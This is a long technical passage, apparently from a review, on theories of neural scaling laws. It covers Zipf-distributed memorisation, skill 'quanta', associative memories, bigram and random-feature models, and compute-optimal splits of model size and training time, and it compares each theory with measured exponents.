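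E_n ≈ c·n^(-z/(1+z)), with c = z^(1/(1+z))·Γ(z/(1+z))/(1+z)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The constant stays between 0.88 and 1.22 for every z up to 1, so it affects the error far less than z does. After 10,000 examples, the error is about 0.009 at z = 1 and about 0.51 at z = 0.1. The learner at z = 0.1 has stored about 5,600 different inputs, compared with about 180 at z = 1, but about half of the inputs it meets are still new.

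Other distributions give other curves.

| Input probabilities | Expected error | Error at n = 10,000 | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| M = 1,000 equally likely inputs | e^(-n/M) | 0.00005 | 693 more examples |
| exponential, θ_i ∝ e^(-γi), γ = 0.1 | 1/(γn) | 0.001 | 2 times |
| Zipf, z = 1 | 0.89·n^(-0.5) | 0.009 | 4 times |
| Zipf, z = 0.1 | 1.18·n^(-0.09) | 0.51 | 2,048 times |

In the exponential case, the error follows a power law even though the probabilities do not. Hutter showed that for any infinite list, however fast the probabilities fall, the error is at least of order 1/n for infinitely many values of n. A power-law learning curve is therefore weak evidence of a power law in the data. An exponent well below 1 is better evidence, because in this model it requires a tail of rare inputs that is heavier than exponential. Hoffmann's data exponent of 0.28 corresponds to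 z = 0.39.

Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, points out that researchers who studied debugging, assembly and repair work had already derived the formula's exponent for people. He concludes that the shape of a learning curve depends mainly on how often different situations occur and only secondarily on the learner. His version also allows forgetting. Each time a situation occurs, a learner who hasn't mastered it does so with probability w, and a learner who has mastered it forgets it with probability u, so the error levels off at u/(w + u). A measured curve can therefore level off because of forgetting as well as noise in the data.

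### Noise in the curve and in the labels

A single run of Hutter's learner produces a jagged curve, because the error on the next input after n examples is either 0 or 1. This error has mean E_n and variance E_n·(1 − E_n), so once errors are rare, its standard deviation is about √E_n, which is much larger than the mean. At z = 1 and n = 10,000, the mean is 0.009 and the standard deviation is 0.094. Even an average over 100 runs has a standard error about as large as the mean.

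Averaging errors over time works much better. The learner predicts each example before storing it, and its total number of errors is divided by n. For Zipf data, this running average has the same exponent as E_n, and its standard deviation relative to its mean shrinks as n^(-1/(2+2z)). Hutter found that one run is then enough for a usable curve. Testing each trained network on many new inputs also removes most of this noise.

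Labels can also be noisy. The learner must then average the labels it has seen for each input, and the loss falls to a floor instead of zero. Take squared loss, and let σ² be the variance of a label. Input i has appeared about n·θ_i times, so the estimate of its average label has a squared error of about σ²/(n·θ_i). This input comes up with probability θ_i, so it adds σ²/n to the loss, whatever its frequency. The learner has seen about n^(1/(1+z)) different inputs, and together they add

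σ²·n^(1/(1+z))/n = σ²·n^(-z/(1+z))

This is the same power of n as before, so noise does not change the exponent, although it lowers the exponent in kernel regression. For a finite list, noise makes the loss fall as 1/n instead of exponentially. With absolute loss in place of squared loss, Hutter found an extra term of order n^(-1/2), which dominates when z is above 1.

### Word frequencies in a book

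Under Zipf's law, which corresponds to z = 0, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. The most common word in a text is about twice as frequent as the second and three times as frequent as the third.

Hutter counted how often each word occurred in the first 20,469 words of a book from the Calgary Corpus, a standard collection for testing data compression. The frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, and more than half of the distinct words occurred only once. He then calculated the learning curve for a learner that must classify words with these frequencies. A power law fitted the curve reasonably well over the first 1,000 examples, but the error then fell faster than the power law, because the list of words is finite and the learner eventually runs out of new ones.

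The test checks the approximations in the derivation, but it does not show that real learning from text follows the model. It also exposes a difficulty at z = 0, where the formula gives an exponent of zero. No infinite list can have z = 0, because the sum of 1/i is infinite. If the items are single words, their frequencies can't explain a power law that continues indefinitely.

Hutter described his model as "totally unrealistic" for deep learning, though he believed it captured a true cause of scaling laws for dataset size. He discussed several extensions that he considered hard. Continuous inputs such as images never repeat exactly, so pure recall is useless. One standard model of continuous data effectively reduces them to an exponentially distributed list, which allows only a scaling exponent of 1. A learner that generalises must treat similar inputs alike. If the inputs fell into fixed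 cells of similar ones, each cell would act as one item and the theory would nearly apply. But a real learner would probably choose its cells from the data, which would affect the scaling. Extending the theory to deep networks seemed harder still, and Hutter did not consider model size or compute.

### Skills in place of inputs

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed that the items on the list are skills, which they call quanta. A quantum is an indivisible piece of knowledge or ability, such as a fact or an algorithm, that a network either has or lacks. For example, a network that has learned the procedure for adding two large numbers can handle sums that were not in its training data.

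They made three assumptions. Prediction depends on a countable list of quanta. Networks learn the most frequently useful ones first. The k-th quantum helps on a fraction p_k of the examples, where p_k is proportional to k^(-(1+z)). Suppose also that each example needs one quantum, and that learning it lowers the loss on that example by a fixed amount. A network with the first k quanta then has a reducible loss proportional to the total frequency of the rest:

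L − L_∞ ∝ k^(-z)

The exponents follow from how many quanta each resource allows.

- **Model size.** If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, k is proportional to N, and α_N = z.
- **Data.** If a network needs τ examples of a quantum to learn it, the last one it learns has n·p_k = τ. Then k is proportional to n^(1/(1+z)), and α_D = z/(1+z).
- **Training time.** If the number of steps to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/p_k, then α_t = z/(1+z) as well.

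Hutter's learner is the case τ = 1. Requiring more examples makes the curve less noisy but does not change its exponent. The size exponent is new, and the two exponents are related by α_D = α_N/(1 + α_N). Sous and Winer's formulas give the same two exponents when a feature has the same typical size each time it appears, that is, when a = c = 1 + z.

The derivation does not depend much on the assumption that each quantum reduces the loss by a fixed amount. Suppose instead that a network without the k-th quantum has a loss of −log p_k on the examples that need it, so that rare quanta matter more. The reducible loss is then a power law with an extra logarithmic factor.

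In this model, the number of quanta depends only on whichever is scarcer, size or data. When the two are in balance, the loss falls only if both increase. The interaction between size and data has the same sign in language models.

### The parity experiments

Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on multitask sparse parity, a task they invented so that they would know the list of skills. Each input starts with 500 control bits, exactly one of which is on and indicates which of 500 subtasks to perform. The remaining 100 bits are random. Each subtask has its own set of three of these random bits, and the answer is whether the number of ones among the three is odd or even. Subtask frequencies follow a Zipf distribution with z = 0.4, so the theory predicts exponents of 0.4 for model size and 0.29 for data and time.

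They trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 units, on fixed datasets of 10,000 to 5 million examples or on a continuous supply of new ones. On each subtask, the loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped suddenly. These drops came at different points for different subtasks, roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss over all of them fell smoothly. This reconciles two observations about large models: they improve steadily on average but can acquire particular abilities abruptly.

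The measured exponents matched the predictions less well than the mechanism did. For training time, the exponent was 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29. One reason is that the number of steps needed to learn a subtask grew as p_k^(-0.81) instead of 1/p_k, but this alone would raise the exponent to only 0.35. The list also ends at 500 subtasks, which steepens the curve as a network approaches the end. When Michaud and colleagues varied z, the size exponent was below z for small z and above it for large z. The data exponent was well above the prediction for small z. They attribute the data mismatch to early stopping, which ended training before the networks had learned every subtask they could have learned. When they also counted subtasks learned after the stopping point, the number learned grew approximately as the predicted n^(1/(1+z)).

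### Why a skill appears suddenly

Michaud and colleagues assumed that each skill is either learned or not learned, without deriving this from gradient descent. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues modelled the training in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024). Their predictor has the correct function for each skill built in, and multiplies the k-th function by r_k = a_k·b_k, the product of two trainable weights that mimic the two layers of a network. Training has to bring r_k up to 1.

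The gradient for each weight contains the other weight as a factor, so growth in one speeds up growth in the other. If the two start equal, gradient flow with step size η gives

dr_k/dt = 2η·p_k·r_k·(1 − r_k)

The solution is an S-shaped curve:

r_k(t) = 1/(1 + (1/r_k(0) − 1)·e^(-2η·p_k·t))

If r_k starts near zero, it stays there for a long time and then rises quickly. With a single weight per skill, it would rise fastest at the beginning. Frequency enters only through the product p_k·t, so a skill that is half as common takes twice as long to learn. Michaud's exponent for training time assumes the same relation, and Nam and colleagues obtained his exponents for time, data and size. If a model with N skills trains just long enough to learn all of them, t is proportional to N^(1+z). Nam and colleagues define compute C as N·t, which then grows as N^(2+z), so the loss falls as C^(-z/(2+z)).

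A real network must also discover the skill functions. Nam and colleagues allowed for this by adding one constant each for time, data and width, which they fitted to two-layer networks learning a single parity skill. These networks learned about 22 times as slowly as the model with built-in skills, and needed about 800 examples and four hidden units to learn the skill. With these constants fixed, the model predicted fairly accurately how much time, data or width networks trained on five skills would need to learn each one. In a small transformer, the time taken to learn the k-th of five skills grew as k^(1+z), also as predicted.

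The networks took longer to perfect a skill than the model predicted, because a skill depends on several hidden units that learn at different speeds. As the dataset grew, skills also appeared more abruptly than predicted. Nam and colleagues suspect this is because a network treats a handful of examples of a rare skill as noise in the common ones. Some narrow networks used their few hidden units on a rare skill and missed a more common one, so the results for width varied a lot from run to run. The skills in these experiments never overlap, and the model cannot represent one skill helping or hindering another.

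### Looking for quanta in language models

The evidence from language is weaker, because nobody can list the skills in advance. Michaud and colleagues evaluated Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, on about 10 million tokens. The average loss of the six smallest models followed a power law with exponent 0.083, but the largest model did not fit the trend. If this exponent equals z, the training curves should have an exponent of 0.077, but the measured values were between 0.037 and 0.06.

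Michaud and colleagues also tracked the loss on single tokens as the models grew. If every token depended on one quantum, each loss curve would have one sharp drop. Some did, but the loss on most tokens fell gradually or at several model sizes. They suggest that most tokens depend on many quanta, and call these tokens "polygenic", a term from genetics. They concede that a theory of smooth improvement without quanta might be simpler. Their theory is hard to refute with loss curves alone, because it can explain both sharp and gradual curves by adjusting the number of quanta per token.

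A more direct test is to find the quanta and count how often the model uses them. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly. For each token, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, then grouped tokens with similar gradients, assuming that similar gradients indicate a shared mechanism. Many groups had a recognisable pattern. One contained different numbers, each continuing a numbered sequence.

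The theory predicts that the size of the groups falls with rank as a power of −1.08. The measured power was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. That gap is large relative to z, which is the distance from −1. The measurement gives z = 0.24, about three times the 0.083 from the loss curve, and the uncertainty allows anything from about 0.04 to 0.44. The value from the loss curve also comes from a fit without a floor. The size exponent in the refit of Hoffmann's data, 0.35, would predict a power of −1.35, which fits the measurement equally well. When Michaud and colleagues applied the method to a parity network, where the correct power was −1.4, it returned about −1.1.

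The predicted link between the two exponents is easier to check.

| Fit | α_N | Predicted α_D | Measured α_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, refit | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

Only Hoffmann's original values come close, and the refit replaced them. Michaud and colleagues also compared exponents from many earlier studies and judged them too messy to settle the question.

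### Memories of limited size

Michaud's size exponent rests on the assumption that every quantum costs the same number of parameters. Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories*, calculated the cost for a specific kind of memory, which resembles the way some transformer layers store facts. Each input x has a random vector e_x with d coordinates, and each output y has a random vector u_y of length 1. A d-by-d matrix W stores the associations:

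W = Σ_x q(x)·u_f(x)·e_xᵀ

Here f(x) is the right output for x, the superscript ᵀ turns a column into a row, and q(x) is the strength of the memory. The model recalls an association by computing W·e_x and picking the output whose vector matches it best.

Errors arise because random vectors are only nearly perpendicular. The memory of x itself gives the right output a score of about q(x)·d. Any other stored input adds a random amount of order √d times its own strength to the score of its output. Suppose the matrix stores P associations with equal strength and there are only a few possible outputs. The interference on a wrong output is then of order √(P·d). The right output wins as long as d is larger than this, so P can be at most about d. With Zipf-distributed inputs, the best policy is to store the d most common ones, apart from a logarithmic factor. The combined error is of order

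n^(-z/(1+z)) + d^(-z)

The first term is Hutter's and comes from inputs that never appeared in the training data, while the second comes from inputs that did not fit in the model's memory. Cabannes and colleagues proved that no other choice of strengths q gives a better exponent in d, as long as the vectors are random.

W has d² parameters, so the exponent in the number of parameters is z/2, half of Michaud's value. Each association takes about d parameters, and this number rises as the memory grows. The result depends on the outputs, however. At the other extreme, every input has its own output, as in the table of countries and capitals in *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (2026). Competing memories then no longer add up on the same output, so the upper bound of Cabannes and colleagues allows about d² associations, up to logarithmic factors, and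 the exponent in the number of parameters is z again.

Training determines the strengths, which also affect the error. One gradient step on a very large batch stores each association in proportion to its frequency. Common associations then mask rare ones, and the error falls only as d^(-z/(2(1+z))). At z = 1, halving the error takes 16 times the dimension, compared with twice for equal strengths. Many steps on small batches bring the strengths closer to equal, because the gradient for an association shrinks once the memory predicts it well. Large steps store rare associations sooner but can overwrite older ones when space is short. In simulations with large batches, the Adam optimiser, which evens out update sizes, reduced the error. The optimiser can therefore change the exponent in this model even when the data and memory size stay the same.

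*A Tale of Tails* (2024) adds a third limit to the formula, for training sets that contain only the k most common items. This can happen when a model learns from text generated by another model. The missing items have a total probability of order k^(-z), and collecting more of the same text does not reduce the error they cause.

### Predicting the next word from the last

The bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it, brings the theory closer to language modelling. The items in its list are words, and for each one it must learn the probabilities of the words that can follow. In 2025 Frederik Kunstner and Francis Bach analysed how gradient descent trains such a model. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) summarise and extend these results in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*.

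With M words in the vocabulary, the unrestricted model has M² weights, one for each pair of words. Its input is a list of M numbers, all zero except for a 1 at the current word. The eigenvalues of the feature covariance are then simply the word frequencies p_i. Gradient descent learns what follows word i at a rate proportional to p_i, so the loss still to be removed after t steps is proportional to

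Σ_i p_i·e^(-2η·p_i·t)

up to the scale of the step size η. This is Hutter's sum with training time in place of data. For z above 0 and a large vocabulary, Kunstner and Bach accordingly found α_t = z/(1+z). For z of 0 or less, the number of steps needed depends on the size of the vocabulary. They also studied sign descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient component and ignores its size, and found that it changes this dependence.

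Enoch and Dohmatob limited the width. They gave each word N fixed random features and trained only the weights from these features to the next word, which leaves N·M trainable weights. They then calculated the regret, which is the loss of the best model of width N minus the loss of the best unrestricted model on the same text. Let U be the number of different words in a text of n word pairs, and let A be the probability that two random occurrences of a word have the same successor. They assume that A is the same for every word. For N below U,

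regret ≈ A·N·ν + (1 − A)·(U − N)/n

where ν solves

N = Σ_i p_i/(p_i + ν)

and p_i is the frequency of word i in the text. The regret is zero once N reaches U. The first term, the bias, is the cost of having too few features. It has the same form as the loss N·κ in the random-feature model with unlimited data, with word frequencies as the spectrum. The second term, the variance, comes from random fluctuations in a finite text.

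For large vocabularies and enough text, the bias depends on the Zipf exponent 1 + z in three ways.

- **Exponent above 1.** The bias falls as N^(-z), as in the associative memory with few outputs, where d takes the place of N.
- **Exponent equal to 1.** The bias is A·log(M/N)/log M when N is much smaller than M. With √M features, half of the original regret remains.
- **Exponent below 1.** The bias stays close to A until N is a fixed fraction of M.

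Enoch and Dohmatob measured exponents of 0.9354 for WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles with 33,277 different words, and 0.9443 for OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with 50,257. Both are below 1, so z is about −0.06 and the formulas for infinite lists do not apply. They also trained width-limited models on subsets of the two corpora, varying the vocabulary size and width, and the regret closely matched the theory. The regret reached zero when the width equalled the vocabulary size, but some remained when the width grew more slowly than the vocabulary.

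The agreement shows that word frequencies determine how much regret limited width causes in this model. It is weaker evidence about test loss, because regret is measured against the best fit to the training text, which includes the text's random fluctuations. A narrow model incurs regret for failing to reproduce these fluctuations, even though that failure would help on new text. This matters little for the whole of WikiText-2, where the variance term is at most 0.016, and it is negligible for OpenWebText. Enoch and Dohmatob also suggest that the regimes at or below an exponent of 1 match Kaplan's scaling laws better than earlier theory did. But the formula at exponent 1 is a logarithm, not a power law, and they do not compare it with the losses of real language models. This family of theories gives a lasting power law only if the items have a heavier tail than single words do, with z above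 0. Such items might be longer phrases, facts or grammatical rules.

### Similar items

The most serious objection to all these models is that they memorise without generalising. In Hutter's model, storing the label of "dog" does not help a learner label "dogs". Neural networks are useful in large part because they transfer knowledge between similar inputs.

Michaud's model treats each item, called a quantum, as a skill that generalises to new inputs. The parity networks were trained on at most a tiny fraction of the 2^100 possible strings of task bits, but once they had learned a subtask, they gave the right answers for new strings. A quantum therefore corresponds to one of Hutter's cells of similar inputs. This deals with similarity between inputs but leaves open how to treat similarity between skills. For example, subtraction should be easier to learn after addition. Michaud and colleagues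 acknowledge that skills may depend on each other in a hierarchy, but their derivation ignores this.

A small change to the derivation shows what is at stake. Suppose the k-th skill needs a number of examples proportional to k^h instead of a fixed number τ. The last skill learned then has n·k^(-(1+z)) proportional to k^h, which gives

α_D = z/(1 + z + h)

The correction h is positive if rare skills are harder, and can be negative if earlier skills make later ones easier. For z = 0.4, the exponent is 0.29 without the correction, 0.21 at h = 0.5 and 0.44 at h = −0.5. If the effect of transfer between skills is a power of the rank, the power law remains but its exponent changes, so frequencies alone no longer predict it. The parity experiments show such an effect in training time, even though the subtasks were independent by design. The number of steps grows as p_k^(-0.81), which corresponds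 to h = −0.27.

Cabannes and colleagues argue that a language model needs to memorise, and they see a transformer as a combination of many memories, not as one large one. When they trained the vectors instead of fixing them at random, two dimensions were enough to store 100 inputs with five possible outputs without error, because training moved inputs with the same output close together. Fixed random vectors needed about 100 dimensions. Training the vectors relaxes the limit set by model size but not the limit set by data, because an input that never appears in training still has an untrained vector. Enoch and Dohmatob leave learned features to future work, and Novikov concedes that treating each situation as either mastered or not excludes transfer and generalisation.

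A prediction for real text would need both z and h. The clusters of Michaud and colleagues give only a rough value for z, and none of these papers estimates h.

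## Adding training time and compute, 2024 to 2026

The loss formulas for random features describe models trained until the loss stops falling. Developers of large language models usually stop far earlier, often after a single pass through the data. Theorists couldn't use formulas for fully trained models to explain this choice or to work out how to divide a compute budget, so they had to treat training time t as a resource alongside model size N and data n. In a random-feature model, one step on one example takes about N operations, so t steps of one example each use compute C ≈ N·t.

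### From exponential decay to a power law

Take regression on fixed features with unlimited data, starting from zero weights. After t steps of gradient descent, a fraction of about e^(-ηλ_i·t) of the error along eigenvector i remains. The loss is quadratic in these errors:

L(t) = Σ_i v_i²·e^(-2ηλ_i·t)

Every term decays exponentially, but the sum does not. Set λ_i = i^(-a) and v_i² = i^(-b), and let k = (2ηt)^(1/a). Replacing the sum by an integral over s = i/k, from 0 to infinity, gives

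L(t) ≈ k^(-(b−1))·∫ s^(-b)·e^(-s^(-a)) ds

The integral is a constant, Γ((b−1)/a)/a, so the loss falls as a power of t with exponent

α_t = (b − 1)/a

For a = 1.5, b = 1.4 and 2ηt = 1,000, k is 100. At that point, gradient descent has learned mode 10 almost perfectly, but 37% of the power in mode 100 and 97% of the power in mode 1,000 remain unlearned. Because later modes have smaller eigenvalues, training for ten times as many steps increases the number of modes learned by a factor of only 4.6, compared with ten for ten times as many features or examples. This is why the time exponent, 0.27, is smaller than the exponent for size and data, 0.4. When a = b = 1 + z, the time exponent is z/(1+z), as in Michaud's theory of skills.

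### Dividing a compute budget

Suppose the reducible loss is the sum of a size term and a time term:

L = N^(-α_N) + t^(-α_t), with C = N·t

Substituting t = C/N leaves one unknown:

L = N^(-α_N) + (N/C)^(α_t)

A larger model lowers the first term but raises the second, because the budget then pays for fewer steps. At the minimum the derivative is zero, which means

α_N·N^(-α_N) = α_t·(N/C)^(α_t)

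Solving for N gives

N ∝ C^(α_t/(α_N+α_t))
t ∝ C^(α_N/(α_N+α_t))
L ∝ C^(-α_N·α_t/(α_N+α_t))

With α_N = 0.5 and α_t = 0.3, the best model size grows as C^0.375, the number of steps as C^0.625, and the loss falls as C^(-0.1875). With a hundred times the compute, the model should be 5.6 times as large and trained for 18 times as many steps, which reduces the loss by a factor of 2.4.

The derivative condition also explains why the best run stops early. At the minimum, the time term is α_N/α_t times the size term, here 5/3. Longer training of the same model could therefore remove 62.5% of its reducible loss, but the compute lowers the loss more when used to train a larger model. Constants in front of the two terms would not change this share. In Hoffmann's formula, with data in place of time, the share is 55%.

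The minimum is also very flat. Doubling or halving the model size at the same compute raises the reducible loss by only about 4% in this example, so experimenters can measure the best loss much more precisely than the best model size.

### Three resources in one model

*A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) calculates the loss of a random-feature model throughout training. As in the model of Maloney and colleagues, the learner's inputs are N random mixtures of a very large set of latent features. Here the latent features represent the eigenfunctions of an infinitely wide network's NTK, and the mixtures roughly model the NTK of a finite network. The learner trains by gradient flow on n examples.

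They solved the model with dynamical mean-field theory, a method from the physics of disordered materials. It replaces the many interacting weights with a few averages over time, such as how strongly a small disturbance at one moment affects the errors later. *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions* (2026) gives a simple approximation to the result for limited data. The error in mode i starts out as e^(-λ_i·t), as if data were unlimited, and levels off at roughly the fraction that fully trained kernel regression leaves unlearned.

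When only one resource is scarce, the exponents are

| Scarce resource | Exponent | For a = 1.5, b = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | (b − 1)/a | 0.27 |
| Data | min(b − 1, 2a) | 0.4 |
| Model size | min(b − 1, 2a) | 0.4 |

Early in training, limited data and limited model size add only a little loss, which shrinks as 1/n and 1/N respectively, whatever the task. Late in training, the exponents in the table apply instead. Bahri's variance-limited and resolution-limited regimes thus appear at different times in the same run.

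The gap between training and test loss also grows gradually, starting at order 1/n and widening as training reuses the same examples. Larger datasets delay this growth. Bordelon and colleagues saw related behaviour in transformers trained on Wikipedia text. Wider networks always had a lower test loss when trained on 100 million tokens without repetition, but some of the widest overfitted when trained with repeated passes over 5 million tokens.

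The model also shows why averaging the predictions of several networks (ensembling) cannot replace a larger network. Averaging removes the variation between random initialisations, but every network of size N misses roughly the same weak modes. With full training and unlimited data, one model misses a fraction 1 − g_i of the power in mode i, where g_i = λ_i/(λ_i + κ), and an infinite ensemble misses (1 − g_i)². For a power-law spectrum with b below a + 1, summing over the modes gives an ensemble loss of 1 − (b−1)/a times the loss of one model. This factor is 0.73 for a = 1.5 and b = 1.4, and a single model could match the ensemble's loss with 2.2 times as many features.

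To test the exponents, Bordelon and colleagues trained a convolutional ResNet on CIFAR-5M, an enlarged version of CIFAR-10 that allows long training without repeating data. The loss followed t^(-0.38) plus width^(-0.81), where t is training time. For the transformers, the fit was t^(-0.16) plus width^(-0.76). They present the difference between the time and width exponents as agreement with the theory. But the number of parameters grows roughly as the square of the width, so the exponents for parameters are about half those for width. The ResNet's exponents for time and parameters are then nearly equal, at 0.38 and 0.41, while the transformers' still differ substantially, at 0.16 and 0.38.

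A stricter test used the measured NTK spectrum of a ResNet that had to separate animals from objects. The eigenvalues fell as i^(-2.0), and the part of the target beyond mode i fell as i^(-0.15). These give a = 2 and b = 1.15, so the loss should fall with compute as C^(-0.15/3) = C^(-0.05). Linearised networks matched this prediction closely, but ordinary networks, whose features changed during training, improved considerably faster.

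### The phases of one-pass training

Gradient flow leaves out the noise of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a small random batch. In one-pass SGD every batch is new, so the number of examples is just the batch size times t and data are not a separate bottleneck. Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, worked out what the noise does to the best division of compute. Their targets have no label noise. The expected loss obeys

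L(t) = F(t) + Σ_{s<t} K(t − 1 − s)·L(s)

F is the loss of gradient descent without noise. Each step s adds noise in proportion to the loss at that moment, and K describes how later steps remove it. For a above 1, the solution is, up to constants,

L ≈ t^(-(b−1)/a) + N^(-min(b−1, a)) + N^(-1)·t^(-(a−1)/a) + t^(-(2−1/a))

The first two terms are the error from too little training time and too small a model. The third comes from distortion and appears only if b exceeds a + 1. Random mixing spreads a small part of the strongest features over many weak directions, where training recovers it slowly. The fourth comes from SGD noise.

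For easy targets, where b > a + 1, the size exponent here is a, whereas Bordelon and colleagues give the larger value min(b − 1, 2a). The formula for fully trained mixtures supports a. N mixtures miss a total of Σ_i v_i²·κ/(λ_i + κ), and the strongest modes alone contribute an amount of order κ, or N^(-a), to that total.

At the best split, two of the four terms are equal. The phases differ in which two terms these are, which depends on a and b. There are four main phases, and subdividing two of them gives seven regions in all.

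| Phase | Region (b > 1) | What binds at the best split | Best model size | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ia | a > 1, b < a + 1 | time and model size | C^(1/(a+1)) | C^(-(b−1)/(a+1)) |
| Ib | a < 1, b < a + 1 | time and model size | C^(1/2) | C^(-(b−1)/2) |
| Ic | a < 0.5, b > a + 1 | time and model size | above C^(1/2) | longer formula |
| II | a > 1, a + 1 < b < 2a | time and distortion | C^(1−a/b) | C^(-(1−1/b)) |
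| III | a > 1, b > 2a | SGD noise and distortion | C^(1/2) | C^(-(1−1/(2a))) |
| IVa | 0.59 < a < 1, b > a + 1 | SGD noise and model size | C^(1/2) | C^(-a/2) |
| IVb | 0.5 < a < 0.59, b > a + 1 | SGD noise and time | above C^(1/2) | longer formula |

In phases I and II, noiseless gradient descent would give the same exponents as SGD, but in phases III and IV a better algorithm could change them. In every phase, using compute for a larger model is better than training long enough to recover the distorted features.

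In Phase Ib, an even split can arise whatever the target. When a is below 1, the total variance of the features grows as N^(1−a), because the number of latent features has to grow with N. The largest stable step size then shrinks as N^(a−1). The number of steps needed to learn mode N scales as N^a divided by the step size, which is N, so training time and model size grow together.

Simulations agreed well with the theory. For a = 1.4 and b = 2.8, on the border between phases II and III, the predicted compute exponent was 0.643 and the measured one was 0.648. The best model size was predicted to grow as C^0.5, and two ways of measuring it gave C^0.508 and C^0.525. For other values of a and b, convergence was slow, and some exponents were still drifting after a day of computation on one GPU. Paquette and colleagues take this as a warning about exponents fitted to real networks.

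Most of this analysis is rigorous. The exception is that Paquette and colleagues replaced the random mixing matrix in the equation for the loss with its deterministic equivalent. They did not prove that this replacement is accurate enough for this problem, though simulations support it.

### A proof, and the missing variance

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, proved upper and lower bounds that match up to a constant factor for every N and n. Their model also has random mixtures and one-pass SGD, but it adds label noise and lowers the step size during the run. The features are Gaussian. For b no larger than a, and ignoring logarithms, the loss is

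L = σ² + N^(-(b−1)) + n^(-(b−1)/a)

where σ² is the variance of the label noise and each power has a constant in front. This is the shape of Hoffmann's law.

Their main concern was the classical variance term of about N/n, which the law lacks and which should eventually make larger models worse. Lin and colleagues found that one-pass SGD replaces it with

σ²·min(N, n^(1/a))/n

One pass over the data learns only about n^(1/a) directions, so parameters beyond that number hardly change and cannot fit noise. The variance is then at most of the same order as the rest of the loss, so a curve fit will not detect it as a separate term. The paper notes that language models see their data only once or a few times, and that a study with up to seven passes needed a more complicated law. Its simulations at a = b = 1.5 gave exponents of 0.54 for model size and 0.34 for data, where the theory predicts 0.5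 and 0.33.

If b lies between a and a + 1, the variance matters, and the best step size is smaller for longer runs. The data exponent becomes (b−1)/b, and the best model size grows as C^(1/(b+1)) instead of C^(1/(a+1)).

### Predicted and measured splits

All three models give the same result when a is above 1 and b is no larger than a. The best model size then grows as C^(1/(a+1)) and the amount of training as C^(a/(a+1)). Results from real networks suggest a more even split between the two.

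| | Model size grows as | Data or steps grow as |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, a = 2 | C^0.33 | C^0.67 |
| Theory, a = 1.3 | C^0.43 | C^0.57 |
| Kaplan's recipe | C^0.74 | C^0.26 |
| Hoffmann's formula | C^0.45 | C^0.55 |
| Besiroglu's refit | C^0.51 | C^0.49 |

The theory cannot produce Kaplan's recipe in this range, because it never gives model size more than half of the growth. It comes close to Hoffmann's formula, whose ratio of exponents, 0.34/0.28, corresponds to a = 1.2. The refit corresponds to a = 0.95, just outside the range.

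Paquette and colleagues note that the even split holds over a large part of their map and see this as theoretical support for Hoffmann's rule. The rates of improvement weaken the case. Hoffmann's formula and its refit imply that the loss falls as about C^(-0.15) and C^(-0.18), but it falls faster than C^(-1/2) in phase III and at C^(-0.29) or faster in phase IVa. Only phase Ib combines an even split with such slow improvement, for b around 1.3, and it requires a below 1. But the ResNet kernel above had a = 2, and CIFAR-10 images have a of about 1.3. The question is open for language models, since matching the split alone isn't enough to identify the spectrum.

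### Repeating the data

One-pass training wastes information when data are scarce. After one pass over n examples, SGD has learned only n^(1/a) modes, although the examples may contain enough information to learn more. *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* examines how much it helps to train on the same examples repeatedly.

The limit comes from noise. After t total steps, SGD has learned about t^(1/a) modes, and noise in each adds σ²/n to the loss. The total noise contribution equals the power remaining in the unlearned modes when t is about n^(a/b). With that many steps, the loss falls as n^(-(b−1)/b) instead of n^(-(b−1)/a), provided b is below a and the model is large enough.

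Simulations in *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (2025) used a = 2 and b = 1.5, for which repetition should raise the exponent from 0.25 to 0.33. Repetition improved the scaling when n was small compared with N^b. When n was much larger, model size limited performance and extra passes did not change the exponent. Up to a certain number of passes, repeating examples helped as much as adding new ones.

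In this example the useful number of passes grows as n^(1/3), so a dataset 1,000 times as large supports ten times as many passes. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) also finds that the value of repetition depends on dataset size, a dependence missing from an earlier empirical law for repeated data.

### Step sizes, noise and spectra in the 2026 work

The time exponent also depends on how the step size changes during a run. Bordelon and Mori (2026), in *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws*, derived the best schedule for a random-feature model with noisy labels. With a constant step size η and a run of T steps, the loss above the noise floor is roughly

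(η·T)^(-(b−1)/a) + η·σ²/B

where B is the batch size. Large steps learn more modes but leave more noise. The best constant η gives an exponent of (b−1)/(a+b−1), and the best schedule raises it to (b−1)/max(a, b). For a = 1.5 and b = 1.4, the exponent rises from 0.21 to 0.27, so halving the loss takes about 13 times as many steps instead of 27.

If b is below a, the best schedule keeps the largest stable step size for most of the run and lowers it near the end. Developers already use such schedules. If b is above a, the step size should decline from the start, and longer runs should begin with smaller steps. Bordelon and Mori found the first pattern in ResNets on CIFAR-5M and the second in transformers with 125 million parameters. The transformer result is only suggestive, because those runs used the Adam optimiser and the theory covers SGD.

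Other algorithms change the exponent too. *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* (2025) shows this for momentum, which carries part of each step over to the next. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* finds that the best momentum schedule depends on the spectrum, and that the spectra of transformer activations were consistent with the schedules that worked best in practice.

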